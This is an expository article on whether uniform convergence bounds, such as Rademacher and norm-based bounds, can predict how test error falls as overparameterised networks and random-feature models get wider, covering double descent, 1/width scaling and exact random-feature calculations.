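# Whether uniform convergence bounds can predict how test error falls as an overparameterised model gets wider

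## What a uniform convergence bound says about a wider model

In statistical learning theory, a uniform convergence bound is a guarantee that limits the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data, for every model in a chosen class at once. A neural network with far more parameters than training examples often predicts well, and a larger one often predicts better still. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites published results on both sides of whether uniform convergence bounds can explain this, and treats the question as open for practical networks.

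### Errors, width and interpolation

A learning algorithm takes n training examples, each an input x with a label y, and produces a rule for predicting labels. The theory assumes that one fixed distribution generates all the examples independently. The loss measures how wrong a single prediction is. For example, it can be 1 for a misclassified image and 0 for a correctly classified one, or the squared difference between the predicted and true values. Training error is the average loss on the n training examples, and test error is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error.

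A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The weights are the network's parameters, and the width h is the number of units in a layer. A linear model has no hidden units and outputs a weighted sum of p features, so its width is p. A random-feature model is between the two. It is a two-layer network whose first layer computes N random features of the input and stays fixed, so training sets only the N output weights.

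An overparameterised model, one with more parameters than training examples, can often fit every example exactly, noise in the labels included. Such a fit is an interpolator. Its training error is zero, so its generalisation gap is its entire test error. A linear model with more features than examples typically has infinitely many interpolators, and theorists mostly study the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, the minimum-norm interpolator. Let A be the table of features, with one row per example, and y the list of labels. *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices* (2021) gives the solution as

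w = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

whenever the inverse exists. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights, tends to the same solution as the penalty shrinks to zero.

Suppose a linear model has one training example, with label 2 and two features that both equal 1. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it, including 2 and 0, or 50 and −48. The minimum-norm weights are 1 and 1.

### From one model to a whole class

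Suppose someone fixes a model before looking at the data. Its losses on the n examples are then independent draws with a common mean, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of such draws, limits how far the average strays from that mean. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.015, however wide the model. The same inequality applies to a trained model's error on held-out data, but not to its error on its own training data, because the model depends on those examples. *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, a doctoral thesis (Nagarajan, 2021), explains the failure through bad samples. Every model has some training sets on which its error is much lower than its true error. Hoeffding's inequality shows that these training sets are rare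 for each model separately, but does not identify them. It therefore does not rule out that every training set is a bad one for the model trained on it.

Uniform convergence closes this hole by asking for more. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap must be small for all models in the class F together, so the bound covers whichever of them training happens to pick. Ebtekar and colleagues start from a single line, in which f̂ is the trained model and "sup" means the largest value over the class:

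test error of f̂ ≤ training error of f̂ + sup over f in F of (test error of f − training error of f).

This is the one-sided form, which limits only how much worse a model does on new data than in training. Many textbooks use the two-sided form, which bounds the absolute difference and so also limits how much better a model does on new data. A guarantee about test error doesn't need that second limit. For the complexity measure defined below, the two forms differ only by a small constant, but the distinction still matters. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs classification problems to make uniform convergence fail, but only the two-sided form fails on them.

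The cost of covering a whole class depends on its size, and for a finite class the calculation is short. Hoeffding's inequality gives each model a probability of at most exp(−2nε²) of having a gap above ε. Adding up over all |F| models gives |F|·exp(−2nε²), and setting that equal to δ yields

ε = √((ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

A model that stores p parameters as 32-bit numbers belongs to a class of at most 2³²ᵖ members, so ln|F| is about 22p. The bound therefore scales as √(p/n), with the parameter count as the measure of complexity. Nagarajan states the general version in the same form, up to a constant. The bound exceeds 1 once p passes roughly n/11, and from there on it is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

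Counting models is crude, since two models that make almost the same predictions count twice. Rademacher complexity measures what the class can do on a sample. Toss a fair coin for each example to get signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1, and find the function in the class whose outputs line up best with the coins:

Rad(F) = E sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ),

where zᵢ is the i-th example and E averages over coins and samples. A single fixed function scores 0, because the coins average out. A class whose outputs of ±1 can match any pattern of signs scores 1.

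The link to the generalisation gap is a trick called symmetrisation. Imagine a second sample of n examples. Test error is the expected error on that second sample, so the largest gap is, on average, no bigger than the largest difference between errors on the two samples. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping the i-th example of one with the i-th example of the other on a coin toss changes nothing on average, but it puts a random sign in front of each difference. Splitting the signed differences into two sums gives

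expected largest gap ≤ 2 Rad(F),

with F now the class of loss functions. To turn the expectation into a statement that holds with probability 1 − δ, one adds b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), where b is the largest size of the loss. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, wrote out the whole argument in the proof-checking language Lean. A version computed on the actual training sample costs only slightly more, according to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026).

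The bound is vacuous if F contains every function that a large network can compute, because such a class can fit random labels and so has a Rademacher complexity near its maximum. In a 2017 experiment, which Nagarajan recounts, Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and the network fitted them all. F therefore has to be smaller, and the usual way to shrink it is to limit the size of the weights.

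### The norm ball in a linear model

Let F be the set of all linear functions ⟨w, x⟩ whose weight vector w has length at most B, and let every input x have length at most X. Deriving the Rademacher complexity of F takes four steps.

1. Move the sum inside: (1/n) Σ σᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ equals ⟨w, v⟩, where v = (1/n) Σ σᵢxᵢ.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest value of ⟨w, v⟩ over the ball is B times the length of v.
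3. By Jensen's inequality, the average length of v is at most the square root of its average squared length.
4. Expand the square. Every cross term contains σᵢσⱼ with i ≠ j, which averages to zero, so only (1/n²) Σ ‖xᵢ‖² survives, and this is at most X²/n.

The result is Rad(F) ≤ BX/√n, which does not explicitly depend on the number of features, so width can affect the bound only through B and X. The number of features drops out because adding the vectors with random signs is like taking a random walk, which after n steps of length X ends about X√n from its start in any number of dimensions. With X = 1, B = 10 and n = 10,000, the complexity is at most 0.1, whether the model has a hundred features or ten million.

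That separation depends on the choice of norm. If B instead limits the sum of the weights' absolute values, and X the largest single feature, the bound that Sonoda and colleagues verify has an additional factor of √(2 ln(2p)). Widening the model from 1,000 to a million features raises this factor by only about 38 per cent. *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) proves both upper and lower bounds for the whole family of such norms. These results leave little room to tighten the bounds for norm balls, so a much better bound needs a different hypothesis class.

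Moving from predictions to losses can increase the complexity considerably. If the loss changes at most G times as fast as the prediction, the complexity grows by at most a factor of G. In classification, the relevant G comes from the margin, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the highest other score. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin without changing any decision, so the norm means little on its own. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, take the ratio of the norm to the margin as the quantity that matters. For squared loss, G itself grows with the size of the predictions. *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization* (2022) shows that, for inputs of fixed size, the bound then becomes of order B²/√n, which is vacuous once B reaches the order of n^(1/4). For n = 10,000 that is B = 10, where the complexity before accounting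 for the loss was only 0.1.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that BX/√n depends on the radius of the ball of weights, wherever its centre lies, provided the centre does not depend on the training data. A class with large weights can therefore be as simple as one with small weights. Adding one fixed function to every member of a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged, because the added part averages to zero over the coin flips. For a network, the centre can be the weights at the start of training, and the distance from initialisation, meaning the length of the difference between trained and starting weights, can then replace the norm.

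### What grows with width and what need not

Parameter count always grows with width, and in a random-feature model it grows in proportion to width. In a fully connected network, two neighbouring layers of h units have h² weights between them, so the count grows with the square of the width and √(parameters/n) grows in proportion to the width, as *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) points out. A bound that scales with √(parameters/n) therefore gets worse with every added unit, whether or not test error falls.

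The norm of the fitted weights can rise or fall as the model gets wider. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) gives a simple reason why it may fall. If the wider class contains the narrower one, every interpolator in the narrower class is also in the wider one, so the smallest norm among interpolators cannot rise. Belkin has in mind a norm on functions, such as a measure of smoothness. The argument also holds for a norm on weights, but a smaller weight norm need not lower the bound, because the bound depends on BX and X may change too. Suppose the single example with label 2 has k features that all equal 1. The minimum-norm weights are 2/k each, so their norm is 2/√k, which falls from 2 to 0.2 as k goes from 1 to 100. Meanwhile the length of the input rises from 1 to 10, so BX stays at 2, as it should, since a hundred copies of a feature carry no more information than one. Dividing every random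 feature by √N keeps X roughly constant, so the bound then rises or falls with the weight norm.

How the norm of a trained network changes with width depends on the point from which it is measured. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, trained networks of different widths, each with four hidden layers, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As width increased, the distance from initialisation mostly stayed level or fell, apart from a slight logarithmic rise in some of the widest networks. *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024) also reports that this distance falls slowly with width, on rotated versions of MNIST and of a similar set of clothing images.

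Distance from the origin, by contrast, grows as √h. Much of that growth is there before training starts. A common initialisation draws each weight at random with variance of order 1/h, so the squares of h² such weights add up to about h. The spectral norm of a layer, the most by which it can stretch an input, does not grow with width at initialisation. Nagarajan and Kolter give the example of an untrained network. Its generalisation gap is of order 1/√n at any width, yet the product of its squared layer norms grows at least as fast as h^(d−2), up to logarithmic factors, for d layers of weights. Because this product grows so quickly with width even without training, it is a poor candidate for explaining what training does.

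Measuring from the initialisation helps, but the shift argument from the linear case does not apply directly to a network with nonlinear units, because moving the weights by a fixed amount does not just add a fixed function to the output. Nagarajan and Kolter proved a complexity bound that does not depend on width for networks whose units are all linear, and left the nonlinear case open. Using distance from initialisation in an existing bound for nonlinear networks improved it by a factor of √h, but some dependence on width remained.

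The norm also depends on sample size. In the same experiments, distance from initialisation grew with the training set, typically at a rate between n^0.25 and n^0.4. At the upper rate, the bound BX/√n falls only as n^(−0.1), so ten times as much data lowers it by about a fifth, compared with two thirds if B were fixed. The squared-loss version, B²/√n, would rise. Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, shows the effect on a toy problem in which a network with 1,000 hidden units learns to distinguish two concentric spheres. As the training set grew from 256 to 16,384 points, test error fell, but the weight norms and three published bounds rose. Width was constant throughout, so the experiment does not show how those bounds respond to a wider network.

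### Direction, rate and value

A bound can be right about width in one respect and wrong in another, so it has to face three tests.

- **Direction.** When test error falls as the model gets wider, the bound should fall too.
- **Rate.** The bound should approach its limit for very wide models as fast as the test error approaches its own. If the test error of a random-feature model exceeds its wide limit by an amount proportional to 1/N, the bound's excess over its limit should also shrink as 1/N.
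- **Value.** The bound should be close to the test error, or at the very least not vacuous.

A bound can fall at the same rate as test error without usefully limiting its value. For example, if the test error at width h were 0.05 + 2/h and the bound were 40 + 300/h, both would fall towards their limits as 1/h, but the bound would always exceed 40, which is useless for an error rate that can't exceed 1. A bound of 0.3 at every width would limit the error but wouldn't predict how it changes with width. In random-feature regression, an exact calculation finds that norm-based bounds have the right rate in width, though they can still fail badly as n grows.

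Nagarajan similarly distinguishes a bound that is numerically tight from one that runs parallel to the generalisation gap as conditions change, and argues that the second may be more reasonable to expect of an explanation. Tightness alone is easy to achieve, since an estimate from held-out data is nearly exact at every width. But that estimate relies on data the learner never had, and it doesn't explain why the model does well on them.

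In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter list five requirements for a satisfactory bound:

- (a) it is small, ideally below 1;
- (b) it depends on width and depth in the same way as the generalisation gap, for instance by shrinking as the network widens;
- (c) it applies to the network that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, actually produces, with no later modification and no explicit penalty on the weights;
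- (d) it grows with the share of training labels that someone has randomly flipped;
- (e) it falls with the size of the training set at the same rate as the generalisation gap.

Only (b) is about width, and it covers both the direction and the rate of change. Requirement (a) concerns the size of the bound at whatever width the network has. By their account, no bound known in 2019 met even the first four requirements together. They added the fifth themselves, and it can conflict with the second. A classical parameter-count bound, of order dh/√n for a network of depth d and width h trained on n examples, falls with n roughly as it should but rises with h when it should fall. Replacing the parameter count with distance from initialisation corrects much of the dependence on width, but introduces a numerator that grows with n.

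## How test error changes with width in measured models

In most published sweeps, once a network is wide enough to fit its training data, its test error falls with further width and then levels off above zero. With a small, fixed training set, the part of the error that extra width can still remove shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to width. To predict this, a bound would have to fall at the same rate and level off at the same value. However, error peaks where the model can only just fit the data, can rise again at large widths when many labels are wrong, and follows other rates in networks trained on very large datasets.

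### The peak at the interpolation threshold

In the textbook account, test error falls as a model grows and captures more of the pattern, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) measured test error past the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model first fits every training example, and found that it fell again. They called the whole curve double descent.

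A clear case is a random-feature model trained on 10,000 MNIST digits. The output weights were fitted by least squares, using the minimum-norm solution whenever there were more features than examples. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. As more features were added, test error dropped below the lowest value reached with fewer features than examples. The kernel method that corresponds to infinitely many features did better than the model with any finite number of features tested.

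The peak comes from the inverse in the minimum-norm formula, w = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y. When N is close to n, AAᵀ typically has an eigenvalue near zero, so its inverse greatly magnifies any part of the labels that the features cannot easily fit, including noise. Adding features moves the eigenvalues away from zero.

For neural networks, the interpolation threshold need not be at n parameters. Belkin and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 images of digits in ten classes, and found the threshold at about 40,000 parameters, because each class has its own output to fit. With 784 pixels per image, that is about 50 hidden units. A network with 20 units has four times as many parameters as examples but is still below the threshold, where test error peaks. A fair test of whether a bound changes in the right direction with width therefore starts at the interpolation threshold, which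 can lie well beyond the point where parameters outnumber examples.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with larger architectures. They varied the number of channels in ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, and trained each version for 4,000 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, test error plateaued near the threshold, and this plateau grew into a peak as they added wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, test error peaked even with correct labels. It also peaked for transformers trained to translate.

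Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. Test error peaks when this number is close to n, the number of training examples. Anything that makes the data harder to fit, such as more examples or more label noise, moves the peak towards wider models. More data can therefore make a model of fixed width worse by moving the peak to that width. Some of the transformers had a higher test loss when trained on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000.

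*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent curves for a linear model and for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and traces the phenomenon back to work by Opper three decades before that of Belkin and colleagues. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) finds double descent, across several activation functions and optimisers, in networks that learn modular arithmetic from training data in which some answers are wrong.

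However, scaling studies of language models generally do not show the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping and stochastic gradient descent may suppress it. Belkin and colleagues had pointed to the number of parameters needed to interpolate large datasets. ImageNet, with about a million images and a thousand classes, might take a billion parameters, more than many image models of the time had.

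### How fast the error falls after the peak

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, measured the second descent in detail. Their networks had five hidden layers and learned to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images compressed to ten numbers each. For each size they trained 20 networks from different random starting weights. Beyond the peak, the average test error of a network with M parameters was consistent with

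0.054 + 6.4/M^(1/2) − 49/M^(3/4).

The number of parameters M grows as the square of the width h, so the leading correction is proportional to 1/h. The curve gives an error of about 6.6 per cent at 100,000 parameters, 5.9 per cent at a million and 5.4 per cent at infinite width. Between the first two sizes, the excess over the infinite-width error shrinks by a factor of 2.4. A pure 1/h law would give 3.2, but the curve's third term is still sizeable at these widths. Fitting a single power law to such data gives too small an exponent. When Geiger and colleagues left the exponent free in a related fit, they got 0.42 in the number of parameters, or about 0.84 in width. Their data are therefore consistent with 1/h but do not establish it.

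They also averaged the outputs of the 20 networks of each size (ensembling). The test error of the averaged outputs was almost flat beyond the threshold, so averaging could achieve most of the improvement that came from extra width. On CIFAR-10, averaging helped more than extra width did. Single convolutional networks with 40 to 64 channels per layer, just past the threshold, classified 67 to 72 per cent of test images correctly, and averaging their outputs raised this to about 80.5 per cent. The widest single networks, with up to 2,048 channels, stayed just under 77.5 per cent.

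Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, studied networks that were much wider relative to the amount of data. They trained networks with two hidden layers on 100 examples, at widths from 64 to 11,585, with 50 random initialisations per width. Before averaging, they subtracted an estimate of the loss at infinite width to isolate the part that depends on width. This part fell in inverse proportion to width across several datasets, architectures and loss functions.

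This experiment is the cleanest measurement of the rate, but its estimate of the infinite-width loss has a weakness. The estimate was the test loss of a linearised copy of the same network, which treats the output as a linear function of the weights near their starting values. Strictly, then, the experiment measured how fast a network approaches its linearised copy. The copy also has finite width, so its loss differs from the infinite-width loss, and subtracting it may remove part of the effect.

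*Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) reports the same trend in a newer sweep of simple networks, trained on MNIST subsets of several sizes with no explicit regularisation. Once training error had reached zero, test error fell steadily with width, and faster for larger training sets. The plots show test error on logarithmic axes without subtracting the limit it approaches as width grows. More data also lowers this limit, which makes the curve look steeper even if the error above the limit shrinks at the same rate. The slopes therefore do not measure how fast test error approaches its limit.

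### Why random initialisation adds a term in 1/h

Training the same network twice on the same data, from different random starting weights, produces two functions that agree on the training examples but differ elsewhere. Geiger and colleagues explain the second descent by the size of this difference. The trained function is f̄ + δ, where f̄ is the average over initialisations and δ is one run's deviation from that average.

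1. A wide network under suitable scaling trains almost like a kernel method. Its neural tangent kernel measures how far a weight change that alters the output on one input also alters it on another. The kernel is a sum of contributions from many random units, scaled so that it behaves like an average. By the central limit theorem, it varies from one initialisation to the next by an amount of order 1/√h.
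2. The kernel governs training, so δ is also of order 1/√h, and its variance is of order 1/h.
3. For squared loss, the expected test error is the error of f̄ plus the average of δ². The cross term drops out because δ averages to zero. Random initialisation therefore adds an error of order 1/h.
4. In classification, δ shifts the boundary between the classes. Shifts in opposite directions have opposite first-order effects on the error, which cancel on average. The second-order effect remains, so the added error is again of order 1/h.

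Averaging k networks divides the variance of δ by k, and the excess error in the experiments also fell as 1/k. The argument for classification is heuristic and assumes that test error varies smoothly with the position of the decision boundary.

Removing all of δ still leaves the error of f̄. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, measured a large part of that error. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer at each width, combining different random seeds with different training sets, and split the variance of the predictions by source. The variance due to initialisation and optimisation fell with width once the networks were overparameterised, while the variance due to the choice of training set rose slowly and then levelled off. Even an infinitely wide network depends on its training examples, so its test error generally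 stays above zero, and a bound that follows the test error has to level off too.

The bias, the error of the prediction averaged over training sets and seeds, also fell. Neal and colleagues found that bias and total variance fell together even with 100 MNIST digits when they tuned the step size separately for each width. When they used one step size for all widths, the bias no longer fell steadily. So part of a measured width curve can come from how well the training settings suit each width.

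### Why 1/width is the default rate

The same rate follows from a more general argument that does not mention kernels. Let E(h) be the expected test error at width h, and suppose it is a smooth function g of 1/h, all the way down to 1/h = 0. Taylor's theorem then gives

E(h) = g(0) + g′(0)/h + g″(0)/(2h²) + …

The first term is the limit at infinite width. Once h is large enough, the excess over this limit shrinks as 1/h if g′(0) is not zero, and as 1/h² or faster if g′(0) is zero. Bahri and colleagues use this argument to explain why they find the same exponent on such different tasks.

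The random fluctuations are of order 1/√h, but their average is zero, so the expansion of the average error has no term in 1/√h. The term quadratic in the fluctuation is of order 1/h, and the cubic term is of order 1/h² because the third moment of an average of h independent terms shrinks that fast. Bahri and colleagues write out these moments for random-feature models, where the excess is of order 1/N.

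The same argument applies to the norm of the fitted weights, or a bound built from it, which also approaches its limit at rate 1/h if it depends smoothly on 1/h. If the test error were 0.1 + 4/h and a bound were 0.7 − 3/h, both would converge at this rate, but the test error would fall with width while the bound rose. A matching rate is therefore weak evidence that a bound explains the benefit of width. Comparing the sign and size of the 1/h coefficients gives stronger evidence.

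The expansion also doesn't give the width at which the first term starts to dominate. That width depends on the coefficients, which can change with the amount of data, training length and label noise.

### Label noise and regularisation

Label noise enlarges the peak, and regularisation can remove it. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a peak emerges in networks whose units square their inputs as regularisation weakens. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proves that test error in ridge regression on randomly projected features never rises with model size if one chooses the best penalty for each size. Ensembling can also remove the peak. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) finds a large gap between single networks and ensembles near the threshold when the labels are pure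 noise.

If the weight penalty stays fixed as a model grows, test error can rise again at large widths. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) call this the final ascent in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*. On CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent of labels wrong, they saw ordinary double descent with a penalty of 0.0005 on the squared weights, and a final ascent with a penalty of 0.001. More training data made the ascent milder. With 60 per cent of labels wrong, it appeared when they trained on a twentieth of the data, but disappeared with a fifth of CIFAR-10 or half of MNIST.

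Their analysis uses ridge regression on N random linear features of d-dimensional inputs, with many more examples than input dimensions. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise and λ the penalty, and write κ = σ²d/n and λ₀ = λd/n. For large N, their exact formula for the error due to noise reduces to approximately

κ(1 − 2λ₀d/N),

which rises towards κ as the model widens. The features in this model grow in total size with N, so smaller weights can produce the same predictions, and a fixed penalty restrains a wide model less than a narrow one. In effect the penalty is λd/N. Extra width therefore weakens the regularisation and lets more of the noise through, which is why the result is compatible with the proof for penalties tuned at each size.

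The formula can also have a negative first coefficient, in which case the error rises towards its limit as the model gets wider. A bound that falls with width regardless of the noise and the penalty would then have the wrong direction. Without label noise, the first coefficient in this model is zero and the error shrinks as 1/N².

### Kernel-like and feature-learning networks

The limit a network approaches as it gets wider depends on how the size of its initial weights, its outputs and its learning rates scale with width. Under one common scaling, the hidden features of a wide network hardly change during training, and the network acts like a kernel method. Researchers call such networks lazy. Other scalings, including the maximal update parameterisation, let the features keep changing even at infinite width. The test error in the wide limit therefore differs between parameterisations.

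Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, compared lazy and feature-learning networks on learning polynomials without label noise. For each combination of settings, they trained 400 networks, one for each pairing of 20 training sets with 20 initialisations. They showed that the 1/h term for lazy networks is positive at large widths, so a finite lazy network does worse than the infinite one. Feature-learning networks beat the infinite-width kernel method over a middle range of n, but fell behind it once n was large enough.

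Limited width thus accounted for a larger share of the test error as the training set grew. The error of the infinite-width kernel method fell as 1/n² on this task, while the variance from initialisation was of order 1/h. The two are comparable when n is of order √h, so doubling the training set requires about four times the width to stay proportionally as close to the infinite-width error. Networks that learned features still reached this point, but at larger n. To predict how much extra width reduces test error, a bound would need a 1/h term whose coefficient depends correctly on n.

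Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, asked whether networks of different widths learn the same function. They used the maximal update parameterisation and enough data that the networks trained on each example only once or a few times. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, networks of about width 128 and above had nearly the same loss throughout training, and wide ones gave nearly the same outputs on individual test images. The loss became similarly consistent at widths near 512 on ImageNet and around 4,000 for language modelling on Wikitext-103.

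On the two harder tasks, narrow networks fell behind wide ones as training went on. Their variance shrank as 1/h, as expected, but averaging many narrow networks did not match one wide network. Most of the shortfall came from a bias that narrow networks share. In the MNIST experiments of Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, averaging had removed nearly all the benefit of width. Vyas and colleagues traced the bias, in a simplified lazy network, to the average kernel, which at small widths puts more of the task into components that the network learns slowly.

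Late in training, the losses closely fitted C/h^β + D, where β depended on the task and differed significantly from 1. This is consistent with the Taylor argument, which holds for fixed data and training time at sufficiently large widths, but it indicates that realistic networks may not be wide enough for the first term of the expansion to dominate.

These experiments are also a poor test of uniform convergence. When almost every training example is new to the network, training loss is close to test loss, so the generalisation gap is small at every width. A wider network then has a lower test loss mainly because its training loss is lower, and a bound on the gap does not predict training loss.

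Bahri and colleagues distinguish the two situations by what limits performance. If data are plentiful and the model is too small for them, the exponent in width usually lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the data. If data are the limit and the model is very wide, it is 1. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) describes these as two aspects of one situation, in which the scarcer of data and parameters has a task-dependent exponent and the other has an exponent of 1. The 1/h law therefore applies to heavily overparameterised models, where the generalisation gap is large enough to need explaining.

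An exponent near 1 is not enough to identify the cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites a fit of loss against width for open-weight language models, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The researchers who made the fit attribute the decline to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere less as it widens. In a toy model of the same effect, *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) finds an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01 for widths from 32 to 512. Neither explanation involves the variance between initialisations.

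Parameterisation can even reverse the effect of width. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) studies forgetting, the loss of performance on earlier tasks when a network learns new ones. Forgetting decreased with width in lazy networks but increased with width in networks that learned features strongly. Such reversals are rarer for ordinary test error, but Vyas and colleagues found that some ensembles of narrower feature-learning networks beat ensembles of wider ones when trained for many passes on 50,000 images with half the labels noisy.

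## Exact calculation in random-feature regression

Most uniform convergence bounds overestimate the largest gap between training and test error across a class of models. When such a bound lies far above the test error, some model in the class may have a gap that large, or the proof may give a loose bound. Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, removed this ambiguity for random-feature regression by calculating the largest gap itself, in the limit of high-dimensional data. They compared it with the exact test error at different widths and sample sizes.

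### The model and its four quantities

Each input x is a random point on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. Its label is

y = ⟨β, x⟩ + ε,

a linear function of the input plus Gaussian noise of variance τ². Let F₁² be the squared length of β, which sets the strength of the signal. The model has N random features and outputs

f(x) = Σ aⱼ σ(⟨x, θⱼ⟩/√d).

Here θⱼ is another random point on the same sphere, and σ is a fixed nonlinear activation function. The aⱼ are the trained weights, and the loss is the squared error.

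The calculation lets the number of features N, the number of examples n and the input dimension d grow together so that N/d tends to a constant ψ₁ and n/d to a constant ψ₂. Here ψ₁ represents width, ψ₂ represents sample size, and the interpolation threshold is at ψ₁ = ψ₂. In this limit the randomness of the data and features averages out, so each quantity below converges to a fixed value for given ψ₁ and ψ₂. The wide limit lets ψ₁ grow after d has gone to infinity, so it describes a model with many times more features than input dimensions or examples.

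Yang and colleagues compare four quantities:

- R is the test error of the minimum-norm interpolator. It includes the noise in the test labels, so it cannot fall below τ².
- A is the scaled squared norm of the same interpolator, (N/d) Σ aⱼ². The factor N/d makes norms comparable across widths, much as dividing every feature by √N would.
- U is the largest value of test error minus training error over a norm ball, here defined by the scaled squared norm. It is a one-sided uniform convergence bound.
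- T is the largest test error among the models in the same ball that fit the training data exactly. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro proposed this restriction to interpolators in 2020, for a linear model.

The ball contains the minimum-norm interpolator only if its squared radius is at least the interpolator's squared norm. In finite dimensions that norm fluctuates slightly around its limit, so Yang and colleagues set the squared radius to αA, with α a little above 1 (1.5 in their plots). A much larger ball would also be valid, but it would include worse models and loosen both bounds.

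The three error quantities satisfy R ≤ T ≤ U. The first inequality holds because the minimum-norm interpolator is one of the models over which T takes its maximum. The second holds because an interpolator's gap is its test error, and U is the largest gap over a ball that contains every interpolator considered for T, along with many other models.

### How the calculation works

The formulas for R and A come from *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2019). Yang and colleagues derived the formulas for U and T in four steps.

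1. **Replace the ball with a penalty.** Test error and training error are both quadratic functions of the weights, so U is the maximum of a quadratic over a ball. The quadratic may curve upwards in some directions, which usually makes such problems hard, but with a single quadratic constraint a classical duality theorem still applies. It gives U as the smallest value, over λ ≥ 0, of Ū(λ) + λαA. Here Ū(λ) is the largest value that the gap can take, over all weights, after subtracting λ times the scaled squared norm.
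2. **Solve for the worst weights.** When λ is large enough, the penalised gap curves downwards in every direction. It has the form aᵀMa − 2aᵀv, with its maximum at a = M⁻¹v, where it equals −vᵀM⁻¹v. For T, each training example adds the condition that the model fits it exactly. Each condition brings one more unknown, a Lagrange multiplier, so the linear system grows from N unknowns to N + n.
3. **Turn the answer into derivatives of one function.** Averaging over β and the noise leaves traces of M⁻¹ multiplied by matrices of features and data. The derivative of log det B with respect to any parameter of B is the trace of B⁻¹ times the derivative of B. All the required traces are therefore derivatives of the log-determinant of a single block matrix with N + n rows.
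4. **Take the limit.** Mei and Montanari had proved that this log-determinant, divided by d, converges to an explicit expression in two variables, z₁ and z₂, evaluated where its derivatives in both variables vanish. A problem with N + n unknowns thus reduces to two equations in two unknowns.

The penalised versions of U and T both simplify to

(1 − z₂)(F₁²/L + τ²), where L = 1 + μ₁²z₁(1 − z₂).

The number μ₁ measures the linear part of the activation, and μ⋆ measures what is left after removing the linear part and the mean. The equations that determine z₁ and z₂ differ between U and T because only T requires a perfect fit.

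Because U is the exact worst-case gap between training and test error over the class, a better proof cannot reduce it. If U is too large, the only remedy is a smaller class. Calculating U is therefore a stricter test of norm-based uniform convergence than a comparison with any published inequality.

Yang and colleagues also ran simulations without label noise, using 500 features, 300 examples and 200 input dimensions. They plotted the average of 20 runs alongside their theoretical curves for U and T as the radius of the ball varied. Because the simulations used only one width, they do not test how fast the bounds change with width.

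### U, T and R as the model widens

To compare widths, Yang and colleagues fixed ψ₂ = 1.5, τ² = 0.1, F₁² = 1 and α = 1.5. They used a ReLU activation, max(x, 0), shifted down by 1/√(2π) so that its average is zero. They found that U, T, R and A all fall towards their wide limits, and that the excess of each over its limit shrinks as 1/ψ₁.

Their paper shows these results as curves on logarithmic axes. Solving the equations at the same settings gives the following values.

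| Features per example | ψ₁ | A | U | T | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7.30 | 5.37 | 1.83 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 15 | 4.06 | 2.96 | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| Wide limit | ∞ | 3.65 | 2.66 | 1.01 | 0.29 |

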